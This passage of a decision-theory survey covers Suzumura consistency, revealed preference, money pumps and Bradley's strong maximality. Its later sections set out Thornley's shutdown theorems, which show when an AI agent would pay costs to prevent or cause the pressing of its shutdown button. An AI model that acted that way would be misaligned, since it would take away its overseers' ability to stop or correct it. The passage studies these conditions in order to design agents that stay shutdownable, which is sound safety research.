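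Bossert and Suzumura prove the transitive case, for any number of options, by closing one gap at a time. To close a gap between x and y, they put x above y and add a ≽ b wherever a ≽ x and y ≽ b. The enlarged relation is still transitive and keeps every strict preference. If a ≻ b and the enlargement added b ≽ a, then b ≽ x and y ≽ a. This would give y ≽ a ≽ b ≽ x, and so y ≽ x by transitivity, which means there would have been no gap between x and y. When there are infinitely many gaps, the proof needs Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice.

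Putting y above x would have worked equally well. In a transitive relation, one can therefore rank any unranked pair strictly in either direction, a result that *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) derives as a corollary of Suzumura's theorem. Without transitivity, some unranked pairs can be ranked in only one direction. The committee has not ranked x against z, but because it prefers x to y and y to z, every completion of its preferences puts x above z.

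Suzumura extended the result in 2004 to cover many options at once. If a relation is Suzumura consistent and no chain of weak preferences connects any two options in a set, then for every ranking of that set, the relation has a completion that agrees with it. For example, an agent with transitive preferences might rank trajectories only against others of the same length. Given one trajectory of each length, the agent's preferences have completions that rank these trajectories in every possible order, including longest to shortest and shortest to longest, so the preferences do not favour long or short trajectories.

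Acyclicity is enough if the extension only has to preserve strict preferences. Lahiri proves that some complete ranking without ties contains all of an agent's strict preferences exactly when those preferences are acyclic. The agent with ties meets this condition, since the ranking l ≻ s+ ≻ s keeps its one strict preference and breaks its two ties. Suzumura consistency and acyclicity therefore differ only in how they treat indifference. They are the same condition for an agent that is never indifferent between different options, and Thornley's agent is never indifferent between any two of the four trajectories.

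### The consistent closure

A relation that violates the condition has no complete and transitive extension, but adding certain weak preferences always makes it Suzumura consistent, turning some strict preferences into ties. The consistent closure is the smallest Suzumura-consistent relation containing the original. It adds x ≽ y whenever a chain of weak preferences leads from x to y and y ≽ x already holds. The transitive closure, the smallest transitive relation containing the original, adds x ≽ y whenever there is such a chain, whether or not y ≽ x holds.

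The agent with ties has s+ ≽ s and the chain s ≽ l ≽ s+, so the Suzumura-consistent closure adds s ≽ s+. The agent's preferences are now coherent, but it is indifferent among all three trajectories. It no longer cares whether it discovers four facts or five, so this repair is useless to a designer. In the committee's case, this closure adds nothing, whereas the transitive closure adds x ≽ z. Neither closure adds anything for the agent with gaps.

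Every addition is unavoidable. If a chain leads from x to y, and y ≽ x holds but x ≽ y does not, then y ≻ x completes a forbidden loop. The additions are also enough to eliminate forbidden loops. If x ≽ y is any preference in a loop in the closure, the rest of the loop is a chain from y back to x. If x ≽ y was in the original relation, the closure includes y ≽ x because of that chain. If x ≽ y is an addition, y ≽ x was already there. So every preference in the loop is a tie.

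Quasi-transitivity and acyclicity have no such closure. If x ≻ y, y ≻ z and z ≻ x, turning any one of these preferences into a tie makes the relation acyclic, and turning any two into ties makes it quasi-transitive, but nothing determines which ones to change. Bossert and Suzumura regard having a closure as an advantage of Suzumura's condition, and it helps an observer work out what a set of recorded choices implies.

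### Choices from whichever menus were on offer

Arrow and Sen's theorems about choice functions assumed that an agent faces every menu, or at least every pair and triple. In *Consistent Rationalizability* (2002), Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura dropped this assumption and asked, for any collection of menus, when some Suzumura-consistent relation rationalises the agent's choices. A relation rationalises choices by greatest options if the options the agent may choose from each menu offered are exactly the greatest ones, and by maximal options if they are exactly the maximal ones.

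For greatest options, the answer is a test based on revealed preferences. The agent reveals x to be at least as good as y if it may choose x from some menu that contains y. The test requires that the agent may choose an option from a menu whenever the closure of these revealed preferences ranks that option at least as high as everything on the menu. Choices pass the test exactly when some Suzumura-consistent relation rationalises them by greatest options.

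The test is necessary because any relation that rationalises the choices by greatest options must include all the revealed preferences. If that relation is Suzumura consistent, it must also include their closure, which is the smallest Suzumura-consistent relation that includes them. An option that passes the test is therefore greatest on its menu. The test is sufficient because the closure can serve as the rationalising relation. Every option that the agent may choose is greatest under the closure, and the test ensures that the agent may choose every greatest option.

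Marcel Richter had given similar tests in 1971, one using revealed preferences as they stand and another using their transitive closure.

| Relation used in the test | Choices that pass are those rationalised by the greatest options of |
|---|---|
| revealed preference | some relation |
| its consistent closure | some Suzumura-consistent relation |
| its transitive closure | some complete and transitive relation |

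The agent that was offered only pairs, and took x over y, y over z and z over x, satisfies the weak axiom. Its choices also pass Richter's test for rationalization by some relation, but they fail the test for rationalization by a Suzumura-consistent relation. Its revealed preferences form a loop, so their transitive closure ranks all three options as equally good. The agent should therefore be willing to choose y from {x, y}, but it chose only x.

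An example with three menus separates Suzumura consistency from transitivity. The agent may choose x or w from {x, y, w}, chooses only y from {y, z}, and chooses only w from {x, y, z, w}. The first two choices imply that x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z. A transitive agent would therefore regard x as at least as good as everything on the largest menu and would be willing to choose it. A Suzumura-consistent agent need not rank x against z, so x need not be greatest on that menu and the agent can reject it.

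When preferences have gaps, though, it matters whether the agent chooses greatest or maximal options. Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura show that some choices have a Suzumura-consistent rationalisation by maximal options but none by greatest options, and that the reverse can also hold. In their example of the first case, the choices match those that Thornley's agent makes from pairs of s, s+ and l. The agent may choose either option from {s, l} and either from {s+, l}, but only s+ from {s, s+}. The single preference s+ ≻ s rationalises these choices by maximal options. Rationalising them by greatest options would require s ~ l, l ~ s+ and s+ ≻ s, which is a loop that Suzumura consistency forbids.

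For an example of the reverse, suppose that the agent may choose either option from {x, y} and either from {x, z}, but only x from {x, y, z}. A relation with x ~ y, x ~ z and a gap between y and z rationalises this by greatest options, since x is the only option ranked against both of the others. No relation rationalises it by maximal options. The agent may choose y from {x, y}, so x is not strictly preferred to y, and y can fail to be maximal in {x, y, z} only if z is strictly preferred to it. By the same reasoning, y must be strictly preferred to z, which is impossible if z is strictly preferred to y.

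Bossert and Suzumura developed a method that also covers choices by maximal options. It pairs each option the agent rejects from a menu with another option on that menu that accounts for the rejection. For maximal options, two requirements are enough: the agent never chooses the first option in a pair when the second is available, and the pairs never form a loop. One can then treat each pair as a strict preference for the second option over the first. In the running example, s+ accounts for every rejection of s, and no other option is rejected.

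Both requirements concern only strict preferences, so an observer can't tell whether an agent that chooses maximal options is Suzumura consistent or merely acyclic. Deleting all the ties between different options from any acyclic relation leaves the maximal options on every menu unchanged. The new relation is Suzumura consistent because it has no such ties and no strict loops. This operation turns the agent with ties into the agent with gaps. An observer can distinguish the two conditions only if ties affect behaviour in some other way, as they do in trades and under strong maximality, a later choice rule.

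### The money pump

Bossert and Suzumura argue that the condition is exactly what an agent needs to avoid becoming a money pump. They start with Raiffa's example of Mr Jones, who has cyclic preferences over three properties. Suppose he owns property A. A realtor offers to exchange it for C for a small premium, and he accepts because he prefers C to A. He then pays a second premium to exchange C for B and a third to exchange B for A, so he has paid three premiums and owns A again.

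One strict preference in the loop is enough for a money pump if the agent accepts even exchanges. Bossert and Suzumura assume that an agent is willing to exchange an option for any other that it regards as at least as good. Suppose the agent with ties is on course for s+. It is indifferent between s+ and l, and between l and s, so it will trade s+ for l and then l for s. But it strictly prefers s+ to s, so it will pay to get s+ back. It is then back where it started, minus the payment, and someone could repeat the process.

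On the same assumption, a Suzumura-consistent agent is safe. If it starts with xₖ and repeatedly exchanges what it has for something at least as good until it has x₀, then x₀ ≽ … ≽ xₖ. Suzumura consistency rules out xₖ ≻ x₀, so the agent will not pay to get xₖ back.

This money pump works only if the agent accepts even exchanges. An agent that trades only for something strictly better can decline l when it has s+. Only a loop of strict preferences can exploit such an agent, so acyclicity would be enough to protect it. Adding a small bonus to each even exchange would not always tempt the agent with ties, because it is insensitive to some bonuses, such as the improvement from s to s+. Later writers call a money pump that relies on even exchanges non-forcing, because the agent's preferences permit the trades without requiring them.

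The assumption has the opposite effect for an agent with gaps. When the agent has s+ and is offered l, it does not regard l as at least as good, so on Bossert and Suzumura's account it refuses and never reaches s. If the agent may instead choose any maximal option, it can trade s+ for l and then l for s, after which it would pay to return to s+, just as the agent with ties would. Its preferences are Suzumura consistent even if it makes these trades. Suzumura consistency therefore protects an agent from this money pump only if the agent also declines to trade what it has for an option that it has not ranked against its current one.

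## Choice rules for incomplete preferences, 2006 to 2015

Suzumura consistency limits what an agent may prefer, but it leaves open which options the agent may choose when some of them are unranked. Two later papers address this question. In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) reject the common belief among economists that the preferences revealed by people's choices must be complete. They argue that an observer can sometimes tell from someone's choices that the person is undecided between two options rather than indifferent.

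### The weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority

When an agent may choose x from a menu, economists usually infer that it regards x as at least as good as every other option. Eliaz and Ok infer only that x is not inferior to any of them. If the agent may choose l from {s+, l}, then it does not strictly prefer s+ to l, but it may or may not have ranked them.

The ordinary weak axiom takes one comparison as enough. If the agent may choose x from a menu that also contains y, and on some other occasion it may choose y when x is available, then it must be willing to choose y from the original menu. Eliaz and Ok's weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority asks for a comparison with every chosen option:

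> Let y be on menu A. If, for every x in C(A), the agent may choose y from some menu containing x, then y is in C(A).

So an agent may reject y only if C(A) contains some option in whose presence it never chooses y.

Thornley's fact-finding agent satisfies Eliaz and Ok's axiom but violates the ordinary one. It may choose s from {s, l}, but from {s, s+, l} it may choose only s+ or l. The ordinary axiom requires it to be willing to choose s from the larger menu too. Eliaz and Ok's axiom would require this only if the agent were also willing to choose s from some menu containing s+, and it never is.

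With finitely many options and every menu available, an agent satisfies the axiom if and only if its choices are the maximal options of some transitive preference relation, complete or not. Suppose first that the agent chooses the maximal options of a transitive relation. If it rejects y from A, then, as in the proof for quasi-transitive preferences, it strictly prefers some option in C(A) to y, so it never chooses y from a menu containing that option.

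For the other direction, the axiom implies three of the older conditions on choice functions:

- *α.* If the agent may choose y from a large menu, that menu contains everything it may choose from any smaller one, so y stays choosable on every smaller menu that contains it.
- *γ.* If the agent may choose y from A and from B, everything it may choose from A∪B lies in one of the two, so y is choosable from A∪B.
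- *The Aizerman condition.* If C(B) ⊆ A ⊆ B and the agent may choose y from A, then A contains everything in C(B), so y is in C(B).

Together, these conditions guarantee that the agent's choices are the greatest options under some complete, quasi-transitive relation. Replacing every tie between different options with a preferential gap makes that relation transitive, and its maximal options are still the agent's choices.

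The axiom therefore picks out a class of choice functions that social choice theorists had already described in the 1970s. The same choices can be explained either by complete preferences with intransitive indifference, as those theorists assumed, or by transitive but incomplete preferences, as Eliaz and Ok assume.

If an observer assumes transitivity, the sweetening test rules out a tie between s and l, and worsening s+ to s rules out a tie between s+ and l. When two options stand in the same relations to every other option, the agent's choices are consistent with both a tie and a gap, and the observer can make the relation unique by recording a tie. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) extends Eliaz and Ok's method of separating ties from gaps to agents that choose at random.

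The theorem requires choices from every menu. *What kind of preference maximization does the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority characterize?* (Lombardi 2010) covers any collection of menus. It shows that the axiom holds exactly when there is an asymmetric dominance relation such that, on each menu, no option dominates a chosen one and each rejected option is dominated by at least one chosen option. This relation can contain cycles, so an agent that has faced only pairs satisfies the axiom even if it chose x over y, y over z and z over x. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro 2025) finds that testing for a genuine incomplete preference becomes computationally hard when researchers cannot choose the menus.

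The axiom also excludes some preferences that Suzumura consistency allows. For example, the committee prefers x to y and y to z but has not ranked x against z. If it chooses maximal options, it chooses only x from {x, y, z} but may choose z from {x, z}. Since z may be chosen when x is available, and x is the only option chosen from {x, y, z}, the axiom requires that z be choosable from {x, y, z} too. Anyone who thinks the committee's preferences are reasonable must reject either the axiom or the rule of choosing maximal options.

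### Bradley's case against requiring transitivity

Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, defends preferences of this general kind. He regards it as fairly uncontroversial that a rational agent can have gaps in its preferences. He argues that transitivity is too strong a requirement for such an agent because it forces the agent to rank pairs it may have no good way of comparing.

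His example is a teacher who ranks three students by ranges of marks.

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one student as better at a subject only if that student's whole range lies above the other's. Ann is better than Bob at maths, and their English ranges overlap, so the teacher ranks Ann above Bob. Carol is better than Bob at maths but worse at English, so the teacher ranks them equally. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol. Bradley says that rationality does not compel her to do so, though he does not say that it would be wrong.

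He instead requires Suzumura consistency, which he concludes is the appropriate consistency condition for an agent with incomplete preferences. He cites its protection against money pumps, the extension theorem, and the fact that it becomes full transitivity once preferences are complete.

The teacher is an imperfect example, because her method can also violate Suzumura consistency. Suppose Dana joins the class with 90–100 in maths and 55–65 in English. Dana is better than Carol at maths and level with her in English, so the teacher ranks Dana above Carol. But Dana and Bob are each better at one subject, so the teacher ranks them equally, as she does Bob and Carol. The result is Dana ≻ Carol ~ Bob ~ Dana, the same loop as for the agent with ties. The loop arises because the teacher treats "each is better at something" as a tie. If she recorded a gap instead, this loop would disappear, and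 her ranking of the original three students would be transitive.

But Bradley's general point does not depend on her method. The committee has no ties, and it also leaves unranked a pair that transitivity would require it to rank. The best reply for a defender of transitivity is that the teacher's other judgements already imply the missing preference. Every complete and transitive extension of Ann ≻ Bob ~ Carol puts Ann above Carol, so she can fill the gap in only one way if she keeps those judgements. Bradley and the defender disagree about whether the teacher is irrational until she fills it, or whether her preferences are merely incomplete.

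Economists have mostly relaxed completeness and transitivity one at a time. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports that experimental data on choice under uncertainty show violations of both together, and that nobody has yet tested a model that drops both. Such models would even allow strict preferences to form cycles, which Bradley's condition forbids.

### Strong maximality

Bradley starts from two principles. The first is that an agent should never choose an option when it strictly prefers another on the menu. The second is that if it is indifferent between two options on a menu, it should be willing to choose both or neither. These principles don't settle how to choose when the agent has preferential gaps, and choosing maximal options can violate the second.

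The following preferences show this: s+ ≻ s, s ~ l, and a gap between s+ and l. They have the same structure as the Ann, Bob and Carol example. Suzumura consistency allows them, although transitivity forbids them. On the menu {s, s+, l}, l is maximal because nothing is strictly preferred to it, but s is not maximal because s+ is strictly preferred to it. The agent would therefore be willing to choose l but not s, even though it regards them as equally good.

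Bradley's alternative is strong maximality, which the agent can apply in steps:

1. Remove every option to which the agent strictly prefers something on the menu.
2. Remove every remaining option that is tied with one already removed.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing more to remove. The agent may choose anything that is left.

Equivalently, the agent may choose an option unless a chain of ties on the menu connects it to a strictly dispreferred option. From {s, s+, l}, the agent removes s because it strictly prefers s+, then l because l is tied with s, leaving s+.

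| Menu | Greatest | Maximal | Strongly maximal |
|---|---|---|---|
| {s, s+} | s+ | s+ | s+ |
| {s, l} | s, l | s, l | s, l |
| {s+, l} | none | s+, l | s+, l |
| {s, s+, l} | none | s+, l | s+ |

These choices break γ, under which an option choosable from each of two menus must be choosable from their union. The agent may choose l from {s, l} and from {s+, l} but not from {s, s+, l}. The choices satisfy α, because s+ is the only option choosable from the full menu and it is also choosable from both smaller menus that contain it. Bradley proves that choices made this way always satisfy α. Every strict preference and every chain of ties on a small menu is also present on any larger menu that contains it, so the agent also removes from the larger menu whatever it removes from the smaller one.

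The Aizerman condition fails along with γ. The agent would not choose s from the full menu, yet deleting s makes l choosable. Path independence therefore fails, so the order in which the agent considers its options can matter. If it first compares s with s+ and then the winner with l, it may end up with l. Eliaz and Ok's axiom fails too, because s+ is the only option the agent may choose from the full menu, yet it may choose l from a menu that contains s+.

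None of this happens if preferences are transitive. Suppose that the agent removes option A because a chain of ties connects it to option B, and the agent strictly prefers option C to B. By transitivity, A and B are tied, and the agent strictly prefers C to A as well. Step 1 would already have removed both A and B, so the strongly maximal options are exactly the maximal ones.

This argument needs only that x ≻ y and y ~ z together imply x ≻ z, which is weaker than full transitivity. Bradley shows that strongly maximal choice, when it always selects at least one option, satisfies γ exactly when preferences have this property. If they lack it, there are options with x ≻ y and y ~ z but not x ≻ z. Suzumura consistency rules out z ≽ x, which would complete a cycle, so x and z must be unranked. The table shows this pattern, with s+, s and l as x, y and z.

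### When something is left to choose

Bradley's main theorem is that, for finitely many options, strong maximality leaves at least one option on every menu if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. Acyclicity is the corresponding necessary and sufficient condition for every menu to have a maximal option.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that x₁ ≽ x₂ ≽ … ≽ xₙ and xₙ ≻ x₁, and that the agent must choose from exactly these options. It removes x₁ because it prefers xₙ. It then removes x₂, either because it prefers x₁ (if x₁ ≻ x₂) or because x₂ is tied with x₁, which is already removed (if x₁ ~ x₂). The same reasoning applies to each later option, so the agent removes everything. This happens to the agent with ties on {s, s+, l}. It removes s because it prefers s+, then l because l ~ s, and then s+ because s+ ~ l.

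To see why the condition is sufficient, we can sort the menu into groups, placing two options in the same group when a chain of ties connects them. The agent removes either all of a group or none of it. If it removed every group, each group would contain an option to which the agent strictly prefers another option on the menu. Moving repeatedly from a group to the one containing the preferred option would eventually lead back to a group already visited, because there are finitely many groups. The ties within groups would then join the strict preferences into a loop that the condition forbids.

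Under this rule, then, unlike maximality, an observer can tell Suzumura consistency from mere acyclicity.

### Working back from choices

Bradley also asks which choice functions could come from strong maximality with Suzumura-consistent preferences. The agent must be able to choose something from every menu, its choices must satisfy α, and two weaker conditions replace γ:

- *Element union.* If the agent may choose each option in A when the only alternative is y, then it may choose at least one option in A from A∪{y}.
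- *Equivalence class union.* Take a group of options connected by ties on A∪B. If the agent may choose every member of the group from A, and every member from B, then it may choose every member from A∪B.

These conditions are necessary and sufficient. Equivalence class union is γ applied to whole groups of tied options, so the case in the table does not violate it. The group containing l is {s, l}, but {s+, l} does not contain s, so the condition does not apply.

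To state the condition about groups purely in terms of choices, Bradley needs a behavioural test for ties. He infers that two options are tied if, on every menu containing both, either both are permissible choices or neither is. For Thornley's agent, this test correctly implies that s and l are not tied, since adding s+ to the menu rules out s but not l. But it wrongly implies that s+ and l+ are tied, when there is a gap between them, because nothing on any menu is better than either and so both are always permissible.

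Bradley accepts that his test can mistake a gap for a tie when there are too few options, and he suggests that a slightly better version of one option, or a slightly worse version of the other, would reveal the gap. Only the better version helps with the test as he defines it. The menu can already include s and l, which are worse versions of s+ and l+, and the agent still chooses both s+ and l+. If the agent could also discover six facts in the same time as s+, it would drop s+ and keep l+, which would reveal the gap between them. But the new trajectory would then appear to be tied with l+.

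An observer who assumes transitivity can distinguish a gap from a tie by also looking at worse options. The agent prefers s+ to s but does not prefer l+ to s, so s+ and l+ cannot be tied. Bradley cannot use this argument, because he does not require an agent with l+ ~ s+ and s+ ≻ s to prefer l+ to s. Giving up transitivity removes some of the evidence for gaps.

Any such test is also difficult to apply because a choice function lists everything the agent may choose, while an observer sees only what it does choose. In Bradley's example, someone takes a banana when an apple is available. An observer can infer that her preferences permit the banana, but not whether they forbid the apple.

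### Should an inferior option make a difference?

Adding s to {s+, l} stops the agent from choosing l, even though s is inferior to s+ and the agent would never choose it. Suppose Bradley's teacher has one prize to award. If only Ann and Carol enter, she may give it to either. If Bob enters too, she has to give it to Ann. Carol could reasonably complain that Bob was never going to win and that neither her work nor Ann's has changed.

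Bradley answers that the teacher considers Carol and Bob equally good, so if the teacher rules out Bob for being worse than Ann, the teacher must rule out Carol too. His two principles do imply this. The agent may not choose s because s+ is available, and it may then not choose l because l is tied with s. Keeping l choosable requires letting the agent treat tied options differently.

The answer is less convincing once Bradley has given up transitivity. The teacher's opinions about Bob do not depend on whether he enters, so his entry cannot turn "Ann is better than Bob, and Bob is as good as Carol" into a reason not to give Carol the prize. If it is a reason, it is also one when Bob stays at home, and the teacher should then rank Ann above Carol, as transitivity requires. Bradley can reply that his principle about ties applies only to options that are available together, but Carol is complaining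 about that very restriction, and it needs its own defence.

He considers a related objection, that grouping options by chains of ties reintroduces transitive indifference. He replies that the agent can follow the removal steps without forming groups. The choices are the same either way, so this mostly changes the description. The stronger point in his favour is that a chain has an effect only when the options that link it are on the menu. The agent need not conclude that x ~ z from x ~ y and y ~ z, and it may leave x and z unranked.

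Strong maximality also conflicts with a principle that Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, describes as fairly commonly accepted: if nothing available is strictly preferred to an option, the agent may choose it. Bradley rejects the principle because it can go wrong over a sequence of choices. Someone who cannot rank a safari against a scuba holiday puts $50 in the box with the safari tickets on Monday, then takes the box with the scuba tickets on Tuesday. She ends up without the $50, though she could have had both it and the scuba holiday. Strong maximality by itself does not prevent this, because Tuesday's two options are unranked and neither is tied with anything. Petersen later proposed Dynamic Strong Maximality, which applies the rule to whole plans.

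Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, avoid the effect of added options by describing an agent with two relations. The first contains the rankings the agent is sure of and is transitive but may have gaps. The second contains the agent's choices from pairs and is complete but may be intransitive. The agent first discards every option that is worse than another available option according to the sure rankings, then uses the pairwise relation to choose among the rest. Thornley's agent fits this model with s+ ≻ s as its sure ranking and ties in the pairwise relation wherever the sure rankings have gaps. It may then choose s+ or l from {s, s+, l}. Choices generated by this model always satisfy the Aizerman condition.

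Adding an inferior option to the menu could have a serious effect on an agent with a shutdown button. Consider an agent with s+ ≻ s, l+ ≻ l and s ~ l, and gaps between all other pairs. It satisfies POST because it strictly prefers one trajectory to another only when they are equally long. Under strong maximality, it may choose either option from {s, l+}, but if l is added, it must choose l+, the longer trajectory. If s is added to {s+, l}, it must choose s+, the shorter one. Whoever controls the menu can therefore push the agent towards or away from an early shutdown by adding options that it will never take. A designer who expects an agent to choose this way must ensure that it has gaps, and no ties, between trajectories of different lengths.

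## Thornley's shutdown theorems and the conditions they rest on, 2023 to 2026

The case for giving an agent preferential gaps begins with three theorems in Thornley's paper. In each, he proves that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions will sometimes have reason to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button. To be sure that an agent will leave the button alone, a designer has to be sure that it violates at least one condition from each theorem.

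Soares and colleagues had already proved two results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. Suppose that an action lowers the value of normal operation by χ, to v, and raises the probability that nobody presses the button from p to p + δ. The agent prefers this action to doing nothing if shutting down after a press is worth less than v − pχ/δ. In the earlier example, normal operation was worth 10, the chance of a press was 50%, and the agent could give up 1 to cut that chance to 10%. It prefers to do so if shutdown is worth less than 9 − 0.5/0.4 = 7.75. The agent could also give up 1 to raise the chance to 90%, which it prefers if shutdown is worth more than 10.25.

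Thornley does not assume that the agent has a utility function. His First Theorem even covers agents with gaps.

### The First Theorem

The setting is what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, in which the agent has three actions. The actions affect how likely the agent thinks the shutdown button is to be pressed, but not what happens if it is or isn't pressed.

| Action | Probability of a press | Example |
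|---|---|---|
| *Leave*: leave the button alone | g | 50% |
| *Prevent*: try to prevent a press | f, lower than g | 10% |
| *Cause*: try to cause a press | h, higher than g | 90% |

If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down immediately. Otherwise it keeps running. P(Leave) is the lottery over trajectories that the agent expects if it chooses Leave and someone presses the button, and U(Leave) is the lottery it expects if it chooses Leave and nobody does. P(Prevent), U(Prevent), P(Cause) and U(Cause) are defined in the same way.

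The theorem has six conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is on the menu |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step after each action, and evaluates the action accordingly |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in what it did in shutdown-influencing states |
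| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | The agent is indifferent between lotteries that differ only because probability has moved between things it is indifferent between |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one |

Option Set Independence concerns preferences, so an agent can satisfy it even if its choices depend on which options are available. The agent with gaps stops choosing s when s+ becomes available, but its preferences stay the same. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation allows the agent to care whether someone presses the button and rules out only caring about the attempt to interfere.

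Thornley proves that if an agent meets all six conditions and prefers one of the U lotteries to the corresponding P lottery, it will reliably choose Prevent. If it prefers one of the P lotteries to the corresponding U lottery, it will reliably choose Cause. With the example probabilities, the proof of the first claim goes as follows:

1. *The attempt makes no difference.* P(Prevent), P(Leave) and P(Cause) differ only in what the agent did in the shutdown-influencing state. The two indifference conditions therefore make it indifferent between all three, and likewise between the three U lotteries.
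2. *One preference implies the others.* Suppose that U(Prevent) ≻ P(Prevent). Since U(Leave) ~ U(Prevent) and P(Prevent) ~ P(Leave), transitivity gives U(Leave) ≻ P(Leave).
3. *Better odds are preferable.* By Better Chances, the agent prefers a 90% chance of U(Leave), with P(Leave) as the alternative, to a 50% chance. By Backward Induction, the 50% chance is what it expects from choosing Leave.
4. *Prevent offers the better odds.* The agent expects Prevent to give a 90% chance of U(Prevent), with P(Prevent) as the alternative. By step 1 and the second indifference condition, it is indifferent between this and the 90% chance of U(Leave). By transitivity, it prefers Prevent to Leave.

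The same reasoning shows that it prefers Prevent to Cause, so it reliably chooses Prevent.

For each condition, Thornley asks whether anyone could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would stop the agent from interfering. An agent that violated Backward Induction would not think even one step ahead. Satisfying Better Chances seems to be a minimum requirement for acting sensibly under uncertainty. Developers might be able to train useful agents that violate transitivity or the condition about shifted probabilities, but he finds it hard to see how that would keep them from interfering. That leaves Option Set Independence and Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation as candidates for violation. The alternative is an agent that has no preference between the U and P lotteries.

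### The Second Theorem

The Second Theorem limits how often an agent with complete preferences can lack a strict preference between two options. Its conditions are Option Set Independence, transitivity and completeness. If an agent meets these conditions and has no strict preference between X and Y, it prefers any option better than X to Y, and it prefers Y to any option worse than X. The same holds with X and Y exchanged.

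Completeness rules out a gap, so X ~ Y. If X⁺ ≻ X, then X⁺ ≻ Y, by the same argument that gave s+ ≻ l for an agent indifferent between s and l. Now suppose X ≻ X⁻. Then Y ≽ X ≽ X⁻, so Y ≽ X⁻. If X⁻ ≽ Y also held, then X⁻ ≽ Y ≽ X would give X⁻ ≽ X, contradicting X ≻ X⁻. So Y ≻ X⁻. Exchanging X and Y proves the other two claims. Option Set Independence is needed only because the proof refers to preferences without specifying a menu.

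Thornley illustrates the theorem with a larger version of the fact-finding example. It has six short trajectories, in which the agent discovers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 facts, and six long ones with the same numbers. Among trajectories of the same length, the agent prefers more facts. That leaves 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory.

Suppose the agent had no preference between one short trajectory and each of two long ones. It prefers one of the long trajectories to the other, because they contain different numbers of facts. By the theorem, it must also prefer that long trajectory to the short one, which contradicts the supposition. For each short trajectory, the agent can therefore lack a preference with respect to at most one long trajectory. At most 6 of the 36 pairs can lack a preference, so the agent has a strict preference in at least 30.

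The proportion of ties is smaller on a finer scale. With 100 possible numbers of facts, at most 100 of the 10,000 pairs could be ties. The ties must also follow the order of the numbers. If the agent is indifferent between a short trajectory with two facts and a long one with three, it can be indifferent between a short trajectory with four facts and a long one only if the long one has more than three. An agent with all six ties must therefore be indifferent exactly when the numbers of facts are equal. It does not care about length as such, but it will want to keep running whenever that means discovering more facts.

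Thornley calls this example "unduly precise". A useful agent need not rank every pair of equally long trajectories, and it could sometimes prefer fewer facts. But it needs many preferences between equally long trajectories, and under the theorem's conditions these create many preferences between trajectories of different lengths. The First Theorem then implies that the agent will often interfere with the button.

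### The Third Theorem

Interfering with the shutdown button usually takes time, energy and computation that the agent could have used to pursue its goal. The First Theorem leaves out this use of resources, but Thornley uses the Third Theorem to argue that it often won't be enough to deter the agent.

Thornley represents a trajectory by how well the agent does at each step, such as the number of facts it discovers in the fact-finding example. The theorem keeps the second theorem's three conditions and adds that the agent is indifferent between trajectories with the same numbers at each step and the same time of shutdown. It also requires the agent to be somewhat patient, which means that it sometimes accepts less at one step in exchange for enough more at a later one, and sometimes refuses to give up a later gain for an earlier one. Such an agent will sometimes do worse early on to prevent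 or cause a later press of the shutdown button.

For example, suppose the agent prefers discovering no facts at the first step and 101 at the second to discovering 50 at the first and none at the second, with shutdown at the third step in both cases. Suppose also that, after discovering 50 facts at the first step, it is indifferent between shutting down immediately and idling for one step before shutting down. By transitivity, it prefers discovering no facts and then 101 to discovering 50 and shutting down immediately, so it will give up 50 facts at the first step to delay shutdown by one step.

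The general proof compares a trajectory t, in which the agent carries on, with t′, which is the same until someone presses the button.

- If the agent prefers t, patience supplies a trajectory that is worse early on, better later, and preferable to t. By transitivity, the agent prefers this trajectory to t′, so it will accept the early loss to avoid shutdown.
- If the agent prefers t′, patience supplies a trajectory that is better early on, worse later, and less preferred than t. The agent prefers t′ to this one too, so it will give up the early gain in order to shut down.
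- If the agent is indifferent, both results follow.

An agent with a gap between t and t′ is in none of these positions, and completeness is there to exclude it.

A more patient agent will give up more to interfere with the shutdown button, but patience is also part of what makes an agent useful. Thornley considers training agents to discount later results. Even a slightly patient agent will give up something to interfere, so developers would have to make sure that interfering always requires giving up more than the agent is willing to.

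### Weakening the conditions of the Second Theorem

The Second Theorem does not apply to an agent that violates one of its conditions, but what the violation allows and what drawbacks it has depend on which condition the agent violates.

| Change | Short–long pairs (of 36) that can lack a preference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6, all ties | Strict preferences in at least 30 pairs |
| Suzumura consistency replaces transitivity | 6, all ties | The same |
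| Quasi-transitivity replaces transitivity | 36, all ties | Loops of weak preferences that contain a strict one |
| No completeness | 36, all gaps | Some menus have no greatest option |
| No Option Set Independence | Varies | Preferences that change with the menu |

Suzumura consistency makes no difference here, because any complete relation that satisfies it is transitive. It helps a designer only when the agent's preferences are incomplete.

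Under quasi-transitivity, the agent can be indifferent in all 36 pairs and still prefer more facts to fewer at each length. All its strict preferences are between equally long trajectories, so they remain transitive. But it prefers five facts to four in a short trajectory and is indifferent between each of these and any long trajectory. This creates the same loop as in the agent with ties and causes the same problems with money pumps and strong maximality.

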